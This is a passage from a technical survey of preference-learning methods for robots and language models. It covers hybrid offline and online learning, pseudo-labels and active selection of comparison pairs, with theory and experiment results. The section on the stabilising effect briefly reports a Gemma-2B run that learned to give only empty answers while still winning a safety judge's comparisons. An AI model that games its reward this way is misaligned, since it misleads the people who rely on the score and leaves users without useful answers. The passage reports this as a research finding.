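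To fix this, they compare the latest policy with the previous one and also measure optimism relative to the latest policy, so the comparison improves as the learner does. The regret grows like $T^{(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+2)}$, slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$ when $\alpha$ is small, but no factor grows exponentially with the reward range or with $1/\alpha$. The proof covers a fixed list of responses without prompts, and Li and Yan report no experiments.

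### HPO: old labels in the same loss

HPO is XPO with old data added. In each round it:

1. samples one response from the current policy and one from a second policy, which may be the reference or a mixture of earlier policies;
2. asks a rater which is better and stores the answer;
3. draws *m* old pairs at random, with replacement;
4. minimises the XPO loss on the new and old pairs together, with the bonus computed on samples from the second policy.

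With *m* = 0, HPO does not use the old data and is the same as XPO. A large *m* keeps the policy close to the old data and can slow exploration. HPO weights old and new answers equally, so unlike PSPL, it cannot account for old raters who misunderstood the task.

HPO does not require the old data to cover the best policy. For each policy π, let $e_\pi$ be the difference between the reward gap that π implies for a pair and the true gap. Bose and colleagues measure coverage by

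$$C_{\text{off}}(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N e_\pi(\tau^+_n,\tau^-_n)^2.$$

If this is large, π is wrong about pairs that people have already compared, so the old labels can help to rule it out before it wastes new questions. An exploration coefficient *E* measures how much a sequence of policies can keep being wrong about new responses after fitting the earlier ones. Old data can only lower it. The loss after *T* questions is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order

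$$(V_{\max}+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{(1+m/T)\,E}{T}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ limits the rewards that a policy can imply.

The claimed saving is easiest to see when rewards and dynamics are linear in *d* known features. Bose and colleagues prove that on some problem any purely offline learner loses at least an amount of the order $d/\sqrt n$ with *n* labels, and any purely online learner at least $d/\sqrt T$ after *T* rounds. For HPO with *m* proportional to *T*, they state an upper bound of the order

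$$R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}},$$

where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of independent feature directions that the old pairs hardly vary. If the old data cover eight of ten directions, *d*² = 100 becomes $d\,d_{\text{hyb}}$ = 20, which suggests that HPO needs a fifth as many questions.

HPO beats purely offline and purely online learning only in the sense that its upper bound can be lower than their lower bounds. The offline lower bound describes the worst dataset, so an offline learner may also do well on a dataset that covers eight directions out of ten. The factor $e^{2R}$ appears only in the upper bound, so at *R* = 1, ignoring other constants, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ would have to be below 2% of *d* before the bounds crossed. Bose and colleagues call their result provably optimal, but they prove no lower bound for learners that have both offline and online data.

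The upper bound also has two errors. It depends on which pairs the old data contain but not on how many. With ten old pairs, one for each of ten features and each with a single noisy answer, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is zero, so the bound on the loss is also zero. Drawing the same answer a hundred times does not make it more reliable.

The second error, which would remain even with unlimited old labels, is that the proof omits the contribution of well-covered directions to *E*. With *m* = *T*, each of these directions still contributes at least about 1.4, so the total stays proportional to *d*. With ten features, 1,000 questions and $V_{\max}$ = 1, the proof's own formula gives a contribution per direction of 16.6 without old data and 4.8 when old data cover all ten evenly. Because *m* = *T*, the factor 1 + *m*/*T* then doubles the total. Overall, the old data lower the bound on the loss by about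 24%, far less than $d_{\text{hyb}}$ implies. The true saving may be larger, since this is only an upper bound, but the theorem does not prove that.

The experiment is more encouraging. Bose and colleagues simulated a one-step problem with 500 possible responses and 100 reward features, and gave HPO 500 old preference pairs sampled from the reference policy. Offline methods trained on those pairs did poorly. HPO came closer to the best policy than online DPO and VPO with the same total number of labels, even though 500 of HPO's labels were old. The same simulated reward generated the old and new labels, so the experiment does not test what happens when old and new raters disagree.

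### BRIDGE: demonstrations as a limit on the search

BRIDGE uses unlabeled recordings. It assumes that an expert made them and searches only among policies that behave much like the expert.

It first fits a policy that imitates the demonstrations and a model of the environment's dynamics. It then keeps every policy whose trajectories, simulated in that model, are close enough to the imitator's. The measure is the *Hellinger distance*, whose square for two trajectory distributions *P* and *Q* is

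$$H^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_\tau\sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no trajectory. If the imitator always takes route A across the small robot's grid, a policy that takes it 90% of the time has a distance of 0.23 from the imitator, and one that always goes through the puddle has a distance of 1.

With *n* demonstrations, the permitted distance shrinks roughly like 1/√*n*, and the set contains the expert's policy with high probability. But the constants are very large. For nine squares, four actions and 20 steps, with a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's permitted distance stays above 1, which excludes no policies, until there are more than 800,000 demonstrations. The experiments excluded policies after 20 demonstrations, so they must have used a much smaller distance.

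The online stage extends LPbRL. Among the policies that could still be optimal, BRIDGE runs the pair that maximises

$$c_t\,\|\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2)\|_{V^{-1}}+B_t(\pi_1)+B_t(\pi_2).$$

The first term is LPbRL's uncertainty about the pair, weighted by $c_t$. Each $B_t$ sums the uncertainty about where a policy's moves lead. The uncertainty for a given move falls as one over the square root of the number of times it appears in the demonstrations and online episodes combined. The demonstrations therefore both narrow the set of policies and reduce uncertainty about the dynamics.

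### A regret bound that shrinks with demonstrations

Up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the environment, BRIDGE's regret over *T* episodes is at most

$$\sqrt T\left(\sqrt{\ln\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)}+\frac1{\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}}}\right).$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert takes any action in any state at a given step. The proof uses the fact that policies close to the expert also have similar features, so running the wrong one adds little regret. With *T* = 1,000 and $p_{\min}$ = 0.1, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 makes the expression 5.5 times smaller.

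For fixed *T*, the bound goes to zero as *n* grows. The theorem assumes that the expert's policy is the best one under the rater's reward, so with unlimited demonstrations the learner could copy that policy exactly without making any queries. With limited demonstrations, a learner that only imitates the expert repeats its mistakes in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to *T*. Preference queries reduce that growth to √*T*.

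### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested BRIDGE on two small discrete problems and two simulated robots, with between two and 30 demonstrations. In all four, its cumulative regret was lower than that of imitation alone and of an online preference learner without the demonstration filter. On a four-by-four grid they also measured what share of candidate policies survived the filter, and corrupted some of the expert's actions at random:

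| Demonstrations | No corrupted actions | 10% corrupted | 20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

Clean demonstrations exclude many policies from the search, but when a fifth of the actions are random, even 1,000 demonstrations exclude less than 5% of them. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, BRIDGE performed like the online learner when the radius was large. A radius that was too small excluded the best policies and increased regret.

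The robot experiments depart further from the theory. The researchers built the list of candidate policies by adding small and large amounts of noise to the imitator, so the online baseline also chose from policies derived from the demonstrations. Each question compared the policy that currently looked best with a random one, instead of using the pair that maximised the uncertainty objective. The simulated rater compared ten pairs of trajectories per round and always picked the trajectory with the higher return. These results support filtering by demonstrations, but they do not test BRIDGE's rule for choosing questions.

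### Why mediocre recordings do not work

BRIDGE needs the best policy to be near the recorded behaviour. Suppose the recordings show only route C, which goes through the puddle and returns 1, and route D, which wanders without docking and returns −6. A rater has labelled C as better than D each time. BRIDGE's offline stage ignores the labels, so it would imitate the mixture of C and D. Keeping only the preferred trajectories would centre the set of candidate policies on route C. Route A, which returns 6, shares no trajectory with C, so it is at the maximum distance of 1. As recordings accumulate, the set's radius falls below 1 and route A is excluded. The robot's return is then 5 lower than route A's in every episode. Later answers cannot correct this, because BRIDGE's queries only compare policies inside the set.

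As the table shows, random mistakes in the demonstrations mostly leave the set too wide. Consistently mediocre demonstrations are worse, because adding more of them makes the learner more confident in the wrong policy. A preference for route C over route D gives evidence about rewards without implying that either route was good. HPO can use this evidence because it fits the difference in reward between the two routes and can still explore policies that resemble neither.

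## Reusing old preference labels without new human answers

HPO and BRIDGE can ask a rater for new answers. When no rater is available but the agent can still act in its environment, a reward model fitted only to old labels becomes unreliable as the agent's behaviour moves away from the recordings. PbAIL and PrefO2O keep updating the reward model without new human labels. PbAIL creates labels by assuming that recorded behaviour is better than the agent's own, and PrefO2O copies labels from similar comparisons in earlier tasks.

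### Assuming that the recordings are better

Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024), in *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*, introduced PbAIL (preference-based adversarial imitation learning). It starts with recorded trajectories and a fixed set of comparisons between them, then repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and PbAIL stores every state and action in a buffer.
2. PbAIL draws a random step *x* from the recordings and a random step *x*′ from the buffer, and labels *x* as the better one. This label is a *virtual preference*.
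3. It updates the reward model on the old labels and the virtual preferences together.
4. It improves the policy using the updated reward.

If $L_{\text{old}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the old labels, the reward model minimises

$$L_{\text{old}}(r)\;-\;\mathbb E_{x,\,x'}\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(x')\big).$$

The second term comes from assuming the policy that produced the recordings is better than any other. PbAIL searches for a reward under which that policy outperforms even the best alternative, and it trains the agent to become that alternative.

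Virtual preferences mainly correct unfamiliar behaviour that the reward model overrates. In the Pusher task, a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. The recordings show the arm near the cylinder, but an untrained agent waves it around elsewhere, in places the old labels don't cover. Suppose the reward model rates such a movement 3 higher than the recorded ones. Each virtual preference for a recorded movement over this one then adds 3.05 to the loss, compared with 0.05 if the unfamiliar movement is rated 3 lower. Training therefore lowers its rating, which gives the agent a reason to return to the cylinder.

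With virtual preferences alone, the best-fitting reward for a step is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the recordings to its frequency in the buffer. A step that is ten times as common in the recordings as in the buffer gets 2.3 more reward than one that is equally common in both. If the buffer matched the recordings exactly, every step would get the same reward. Virtual preferences therefore train the agent to imitate the recordings, and information about how to improve on them can come only from the old labels.

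### When the agent does better than the recordings

The assumption is false once the agent outperforms the recorded policy. If the small robot goes through the puddle in every recording and the agent discovers the edge route, virtual preferences rate entering the puddle above moving along the edge, which penalises the improvement.

PbAIL therefore estimates the probability α that a virtual preference is correct, and replaces $\sigma(r(x)-r(x'))$ in the loss with

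$$\alpha\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(x')\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma\big(r(x')-r(x)\big).$$

At α = 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the label has no effect. A small network predicts α from the difference in reward and when the agent produced its step, since the agent's later behaviour is more likely to be better than the recordings. For the first 10,000 training steps, PbAIL pushes α towards 1 and trains the policy to copy the recordings.

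A weakness of this correction is that the network can make every virtual preference fit well, regardless of which step is better. It can do this by setting α near 1 whenever the reward model scores the recorded step higher and near 0 whenever it scores the agent's step higher. The old labels are the only human evidence about which virtual preferences to distrust, so the correction depends on how well those labels generalise.

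### Seven simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested PbAIL with recordings from poor policies, which had reached 20% of a fully trained agent's performance. The table shows average scores over five runs, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for a fully trained agent. CAIL is an earlier method that imitates the recordings but gives more weight to those preferred in the labels. The last column shows an agent trained from scratch on the true reward for the same one million steps as the others.

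| Task | Old labels only | Virtual preferences, always trusted | PbAIL | CAIL | Recordings | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Walker | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Hopper | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
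| Pusher | −4.23 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Swimmer | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

As expected from imitation, the learner scored about as well as the recordings on every task except Walker when it treated all virtual preferences as reliable. Estimating their reliability raised its scores well above those of the recordings on most tasks. On Pusher, an agent trained on a reward fitted only to old labels performed far worse than random. Unlike PbAIL's reward, that reward could not correctly rank the agent's early trajectories. PbAIL outperformed training on the true reward on three tasks, but it had the advantage of starting from a policy that copied the recordings.

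These results used 1,225 simulated labels, one for every pair of 50 short clips. The simulated rater made no mistakes, so the labels give a complete ranking of the clips. A person could in principle produce that ranking with a little over 200 well-chosen comparisons. With only 25 clips and 300 labels, PbAIL's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and it did worse than the recordings on three tasks. CAIL's average score stayed at about 0.5.

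Results with human labels were weaker. PbAIL beat the recordings on only one of four datasets of walking and hopping robots, and CAIL beat PbAIL on three.

### Labels that a model gives itself

A *pseudo-label* is a label that an algorithm infers for a pair that no person has compared. The simplest source is the reward model. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model to a few real labels, simulates new pairs of trajectories in a learned model of the environment, and uses the reward model to label the preferred trajectory in each pair. It then adds these pairs to the reward model's training data.

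Suppose the reward model gives trajectory A a 70% chance of being preferred to trajectory B. If the pseudo-label is also 0.7, the loss for that pair is already at its minimum, so training on it changes nothing. LEASE instead rounds the label to 1, which trains the model to be more confident. This helps if the model's confident predictions are usually right, but it reinforces the mistake when a prediction is wrong. LEASE therefore keeps only pairs for which the reward models in an ensemble are confident and agree, though this filter cannot catch a mistake that all the models share.

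### Matching trajectories from different tasks

Labels can also come from another task. PEARL, presented in *Zero-shot Preference Learning for Offline RL via Optimal Transport* (2023), matches trajectories from a labelled source task with trajectories from an unlabelled target task, then copies the labels across. It uses *optimal transport*, a method for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Because positions in two different tasks may not be comparable, PEARL compares distances within each task. Let $T_{ij}$ be the share of source trajectory *i* assigned to target trajectory *j*. The matching minimises

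$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\big|d(i,i')-d(j,j')\big|^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}.$$

Suppose source trajectories 1 and 2 are 1 apart, 2 and 3 are 4 apart, and 1 and 3 are 5 apart. If the corresponding distances between target trajectories X, Y and Z are the same, matching 1 to X, 2 to Y and 3 to Z preserves every distance. A rater's preference for 1 over 3 then becomes a pseudo-label for X over Z. Under the reverse matching, which pairs 1 with Z and 3 with X, two of the distances differ by 3. But if the middle trajectory in each set were equally far from the other two, both matchings would preserve every distance, and the reverse one would produce a pseudo-label for Z over X.

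Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefO2O* that PEARL's matching can become unreliable when the tasks differ in dynamics or goals, because it works with raw states and actions. PEARL also requires both tasks to describe states and actions with the same number of variables.

### PrefO2O: learning what comparisons have in common

Wang and colleagues instead match pairs in a learned space. In the offline phase, they collect 100 human labels for each of one to three source tasks and train three networks together:

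- The *trajectory encoder* turns a segment into a vector *z*. Each task has its own input layer, so robots with different numbers of joints can share the remaining layers. The encoder averages over the steps of the segment.
- The *preference encoder* takes the difference $\Delta z=z_A-z_B$ between two segments and compresses it into a vector *e*. It is part of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a smooth, compact representation by reconstructing its input. Two further loss terms make *e* predict the rater's choice and give it a similar mean and spread in every source task.
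- The *shared reward model* assigns a reward to each *z*, using the logistic model on labels from all the source tasks.

In the online phase, the agent starts the new task with the trajectory encoder and shared reward model and continues to train both, while the preference encoder stays fixed. PrefO2O then runs the PEBBLE loop with pseudo-labels in place of a rater's answers. It encodes pairs of the agent's recent segments and matches them with the labelled source pairs, using the same kind of optimal transport as PEARL. It then labels each new pair by a weighted vote over the labels of the matched source pairs, with weights proportional to their shares of the match.

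Each pseudo-label also gets a weight, which is the winning label's share of the vote multiplied by $e^{-D/\bar D}$, where *D* is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the new pair and $\bar D$ is its average error on source pairs. If 70% of the vote favours segment A and the error is average, the weight is 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26. If the error is twice the average, the weight falls to 0.09. Pairs unlike anything in the source tasks therefore have little influence. PrefO2O also starts with batches in which only 20% of the pairs are unfamiliar and gradually raises this share.

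Neither number shows whether a matching has reversed all the labels. Swapping the two segments in a pair changes $\Delta z$ to $-\Delta z$ and reverses the preference. Suppose there are two source pairs, at +2 and −2 in the learned space, and two target pairs in the same positions. The pairs in each set are 4 apart, so matching +2 to +2 preserves the distances just as well as matching +2 to −2. The second matching gets both labels wrong, even though the vote is unanimous. Real batches are less symmetric, and Wang and colleagues report accurate pseudo-labels, so complete reversals are probably rare. Comparing positions directly would remove the ambiguity, since all the pairs are already in one space.

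### Results and ablations

Wang and colleagues tested PrefO2O in simulation on five robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, two from the Robosuite benchmark, and a walking task. Their learning curves show PrefO2O doing better than a version of PEARL adapted for online learning and a method that used GPT-4o to label the agent's behaviour. It also beat PrefFew, a method that adapts a reward model to a new task, even though PrefFew received 100 human labels for the target task. PrefFew's designers intended it for thousands of labels per source task, so 100 may be too few for it to work.

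PrefO2O also matched or outperformed agents trained on the true reward, or on preference labels computed from it. But those agents started from scratch, while PrefO2O started with a trained encoder and reward model, so the result does not show that pseudo-labels are better than correct ones. A fairer test would give both the same start.

When the source labels came from a different robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points, while PEARL's pseudo-labels became much less accurate. This is surprising because a robot with a new state or action format gets an untrained input layer, and there are no human labels for learning how to interpret its data. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation with PrefO2O stacked cubes in seven of ten trials, compared with two for PEARL, and moved an object to a container in six of ten, compared with one for PEARL.

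The ablations, in simulation with the same robot, removed one part at a time:

| Part removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Learned space (both encoders) | Most consistent loss: slower learning and lower final performance |
| Preference encoder, or joint training | Smaller but clear loss |
| Shared reward model | Slow start, with later recovery on several tasks |
| Confidence weights, or gradual introduction of unfamiliar pairs | Little effect on closing a drawer or window, more on stacking and walking |

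No experiment tested the shared reward model without the pseudo-labels, so it is unclear how much the pseudo-labels add to a reward model that already works fairly well on related tasks.

### What copied labels leave out

Pseudo-labels can help a learner apply old answers to new behaviour. In PrefO2O's learned space, the direction that separates preferred from rejected segments corresponds to moving closer to the object and, less strongly, to moving directly and smoothly. People probably want this behaviour in most robot-arm tasks, so preferences about closing a window can help an agent learn to sweep.

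Pseudo-labels contain no new evidence about what the person wants in the new task. Suppose raters have compared routes past a puddle, and the robot now works in a room with a rug. Their answers can teach it to take short, dry routes, but they provide no information about whether the owner minds wheels on the rug, even if the learner creates 100,000 pseudo-labels from them. Wang and colleagues name preferences that depend on entirely new aspects of behaviour as an open problem. Their benchmarks measure success at standard tasks, so they do not test cases where a person's wishes change from one task to the next.

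Copying an answer to similar pairs does not make it more reliable, and neither does drawing the same old pairs repeatedly, as HPO does. If a pessimistic learner copied each answer to 100 similar pairs and counted the copies as independent, its confidence set would be ten times too narrow.

Recognising a style of behaviour in a new task is easier than knowing whether someone wants it. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the labels name a style, such as grasping an object low or high, without ranking one above the other. A recogniser trained on labelled source tasks identified the style of new demonstrations with 96.4% accuracy. In two tests, robots fine-tuned with the recogniser's labels followed the requested style 83% and 90% of the time, compared with 52% and 50% without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit.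 The user still has to choose the style, and Hong and colleagues note that self-labelling cannot produce a behaviour that appears in neither the source nor the target demonstrations.

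## Active selection and fresh comparisons in language-model training

PbAIL and PrefO2O create their own labels because no rater is available. In language-model training, a reward model or a second language model often acts as the rater, so a designer can get new responses labelled at any time. This raises the questions of whether training on comparisons of the model's current responses improves it more than training on a fixed dataset, and whether choosing which new pairs to label works better than picking them at random.

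### Fresh responses without fresh human labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, studied the first question with small models. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced the human rater and relabelled four public datasets. The offline learner trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those labels with the IPO loss. The online learner fitted its own preference model to the same labels, used that model to label new pairs generated by the current policy, and trained on those pairs with the same loss. The online learner therefore had no more information about the rater than the offline learner.

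At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online learner generally did better, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The researchers tested five explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline learner on the result. It saw the same data in a different order, yet improved little on ordinary offline training, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did.
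- **Quality of the responses.** They trained an offline learner on pairs written by the finished online policy. It barely improved on the starting model.
- **Accuracy at ranking.** The separate preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the policies did. But offline policies that ranked more accurately did not write better responses, and online policies wrote good responses while ranking the fixed pairs correctly less than half the time.
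- **The loss.** Training the policy simply to imitate the preferred response left a gap on most datasets. With this loss, however, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so coverage does seem to explain that gap.
- **Model size.** Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap without closing it.

Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Together with the shuffling test, this suggests that the IPO learner needs pairs close to its own current outputs.

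### How fresh the responses must be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO. They varied the freshness of the training data by changing how many updates the model made before its latest version generated new responses. A program checked the answers to maths problems, and a reward model ranked the responses to ordinary requests.

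| Updates between refreshes | Maths problems solved (%) | Win rate on ordinary requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| No refresh (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| 5 | – | 78.7 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 |

The offline responses came from the starting model, so they differed from the online ones only in coming from an earlier version of the model. Refreshing the responses occasionally worked about as well as refreshing them constantly, which is consistent with light shuffling being harmless. But these automatic judges label each new pair at almost no cost, so the table doesn't show how much fresh comparisons are worth when each label costs money.

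In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared learners given the same number of labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with one label per prompt from a simulated rater, a much larger reward model fitted to human choices. Learners that compared responses from updated policies did much better than one that took all its responses from the starting model. Fresh responses therefore also help when the number of labels is fixed, at least with a simulated rater.

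For each pair of responses, the online learner raises the probability of one in proportion to $p-\tfrac12$, where *p* is the predicted chance that it wins, and lowers the probability of the other in the same proportion. Earlier online methods trained with these two signals eventually collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to both signals prevented this. With *p* = 0.7 and a constant of 0.05, for example, the signals change from 0.2 and −0.2 to 0.25 and −0.15. Versions without a separate reward model did worse than the full system.

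### Mixing fixed and fresh pairs

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared pairs written by other models with pairs written by the model to be trained. It calls the second kind "on-policy", but the model wrote all of them before training began, so Lanchantin and colleagues would call both kinds offline. Every run used the same number of pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests responses to ordinary requests.

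| Starting model and dataset | Other models' pairs (%) | Own pairs (%) | Half of each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The mixture did best in every row. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points, which matches the average for the two Tulu rows alone; the average over all four rows is 4.5 points. With Llama on UltraFeedback, the model's own pairs helped more with maths and coding (by 5.7 and 7.0 points), while other models' pairs helped more with creative writing and recommendations (by about 3 points each).

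*AIR* (2025) paired one response from the starting model with each of four responses from other models. A model trained on these pairs scored 1.38 points higher than one trained only on other models' responses, and 2.56 points higher than one trained only on the starting model's responses. The number of pairs and the distribution of quality gaps were the same in all three cases. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that one response per pair should come from the starting model.

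These results show that outside responses can add useful variety. But the responses in all of these mixtures stayed fixed during training, so the results don't show whether old pairs still help a learner that keeps generating new ones.

### A rule that looks for confident mistakes

The second question is which fresh pairs to label. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule with two steps:

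1. Keep the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over several sampled responses.
2. Generate a pair of responses for each remaining prompt, and label the pairs with the largest margin $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$, where $\hat r$ is the reward that the DPO policy implies.

The second step seems counterproductive, because a large margin means the learner is already confident which response will win. The learner gains little information from near-certain answers, so if the logistic model is correctly fitted, the rule picks the least informative pairs in the pool.

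Selecting pairs on which the model is confident can still work if its confident predictions are often wrong. On average, a label changes the fitted margin in proportion to the true probability minus the predicted one. If the model gives a response a 95% chance of winning but raters choose it only 60% of the time, that difference is −0.35, so the labels lower the margin on average. If raters choose it 95% of the time, the average change is zero.

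The first step has a different weakness, because entropy measures how many different responses the model might generate. A request for a poem allows many, even if the model can perfectly predict what the rater likes. The estimate also adds up the log-probabilities of all the words, so prompts with long responses tend to score higher.

Muldrew and colleagues' experiments suited this assumption. They used two models with about 800 million parameters, at most 768 labels from GPT-4, and nine runs per method. After every 128 labels, they retrained the model from its starting point. When the task was to complete film reviews positively, the two-step rule reached a win rate of 89% with 512 labels, compared with 84% for random pairs and 88% for random pairs with 768 labels. On summarising, with 512 labels, the two-step rule reached 59% and random pairs 56%. The margin rule selected many pairs about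 which the model was confidently wrong.

As the reward improves, such mistakes should become rarer. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this in *ActiveDPO*. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma-2B, but on Llama-2-7B it started well and then fell behind random selection. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model already ranked most of the later large-margin pairs correctly.

### Random selection on four newer models

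In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of two-step rule on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained each model to imitate preferred responses, then ran online DPO for 625 steps with either random or active selection. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges included DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and the GPT-5 family.

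The reported results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs of each method. The table shows how often each method had the higher average win rate against the model as it was before DPO.

| Judge | Random higher | Active higher |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, but random selection did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, sometimes by a lot. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with active ones. With GPT-5 judging general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with active ones, which was no better than before DPO.

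It also took 180.93 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the 8.95 seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes or so on a graphics card brought no consistent improvement here, though they would be worthwhile if they led to a more useful answer from a scarce expert.

### The stabilising effect

A model's win rate can rise even as its responses become useless. In one harmlessness run, Gemma-2B learned to give no answer, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Its win rate against the original model, as judged by Beaver, was still above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured the change in accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

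Here active selection seemed to help Gemma-2B. On harmlessness with Beaver as judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs but did not change with active ones. With DeBERTa, it fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with active ones. The three random runs with Beaver had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce.

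Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar benefit on harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, but on general instructions with the same judge, its accuracy fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random pairs. Gemma-2B lost over 9 points with either method on general instructions with Skywork. Across all 27 combinations, average losses of more than 9 points occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. This is weak evidence that active selection has a stabilising effect, because a single collapsed run can be enough to cause an average loss that large.

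### How far the negative result reaches

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to strong pre-training, which makes almost any sample of fresh pairs useful. That may be part of the explanation, but the selection rule may also have been too weak. The experiment can't separate the two because it tested no rule designed to choose informative pairs. It also used no human raters and no model above 7 billion parameters.

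How well a method of choosing pairs works may also depend on the training loss. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), DPO produced slightly better models when trained on randomly selected pairs than on a dataset's original pairs. The random pairs produced slightly worse models with IPO and with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy.

Active selection did better with Lin and colleagues' own rule, which applies the design-matrix idea from online querying to a language model, using the gradients of the implied reward as features. A pair scores highly if its gradient difference points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. With 50 labels per round, this rule produced higher average rewards than random selection across their models and two tasks, although the methods' final rewards were sometimes close. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the results,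 so the experiment doesn't show whether people would see the same improvement.

### Choosing pairs that the reward models disagree about

The method of Asghari and colleagues contrasts most clearly with the margin rule. For each prompt, their system generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared language model predicts the winner of each pair, and the system queries the pair for which the predicted probabilities vary most across the networks. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

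| Predicted chance that A wins | Size of the average margin | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in every network | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0.95 in half, 0.05 in half | 0 | 0.20 |

The margin rule would select the first pair, and the variance rule would select the second. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The variance rule chose the answers "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison, while the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

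With this rule, training on fewer than 20,000 answers produced a model as good as offline training on 200,000. Much of that tenfold reduction comes from learning online, which also helps when the pairs are random. Choosing pairs by variance improved the model further; Asghari and colleagues plot this gain but don't state how many labels it saved. They also predict a thousandfold reduction at one million answers, but this extrapolates a fitted curve far beyond the experiment.

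The two systems also use labels differently. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, each label trains the policy directly, so an unhelpful selection also determines what the policy is trained on. Asghari and colleagues' labels train a reward model, which then scores many other responses for the policy to learn from. Their selection rule also chooses only between responses, so it never skips a prompt. These differences, as well as the better uncertainty estimate, may explain why active selection worked in one system and not the other.

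### When selection magnifies a judge's bias

Both systems treat the judge's answers as the target. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that active selection can make a biased judge more misleading if the aim is to satisfy people.

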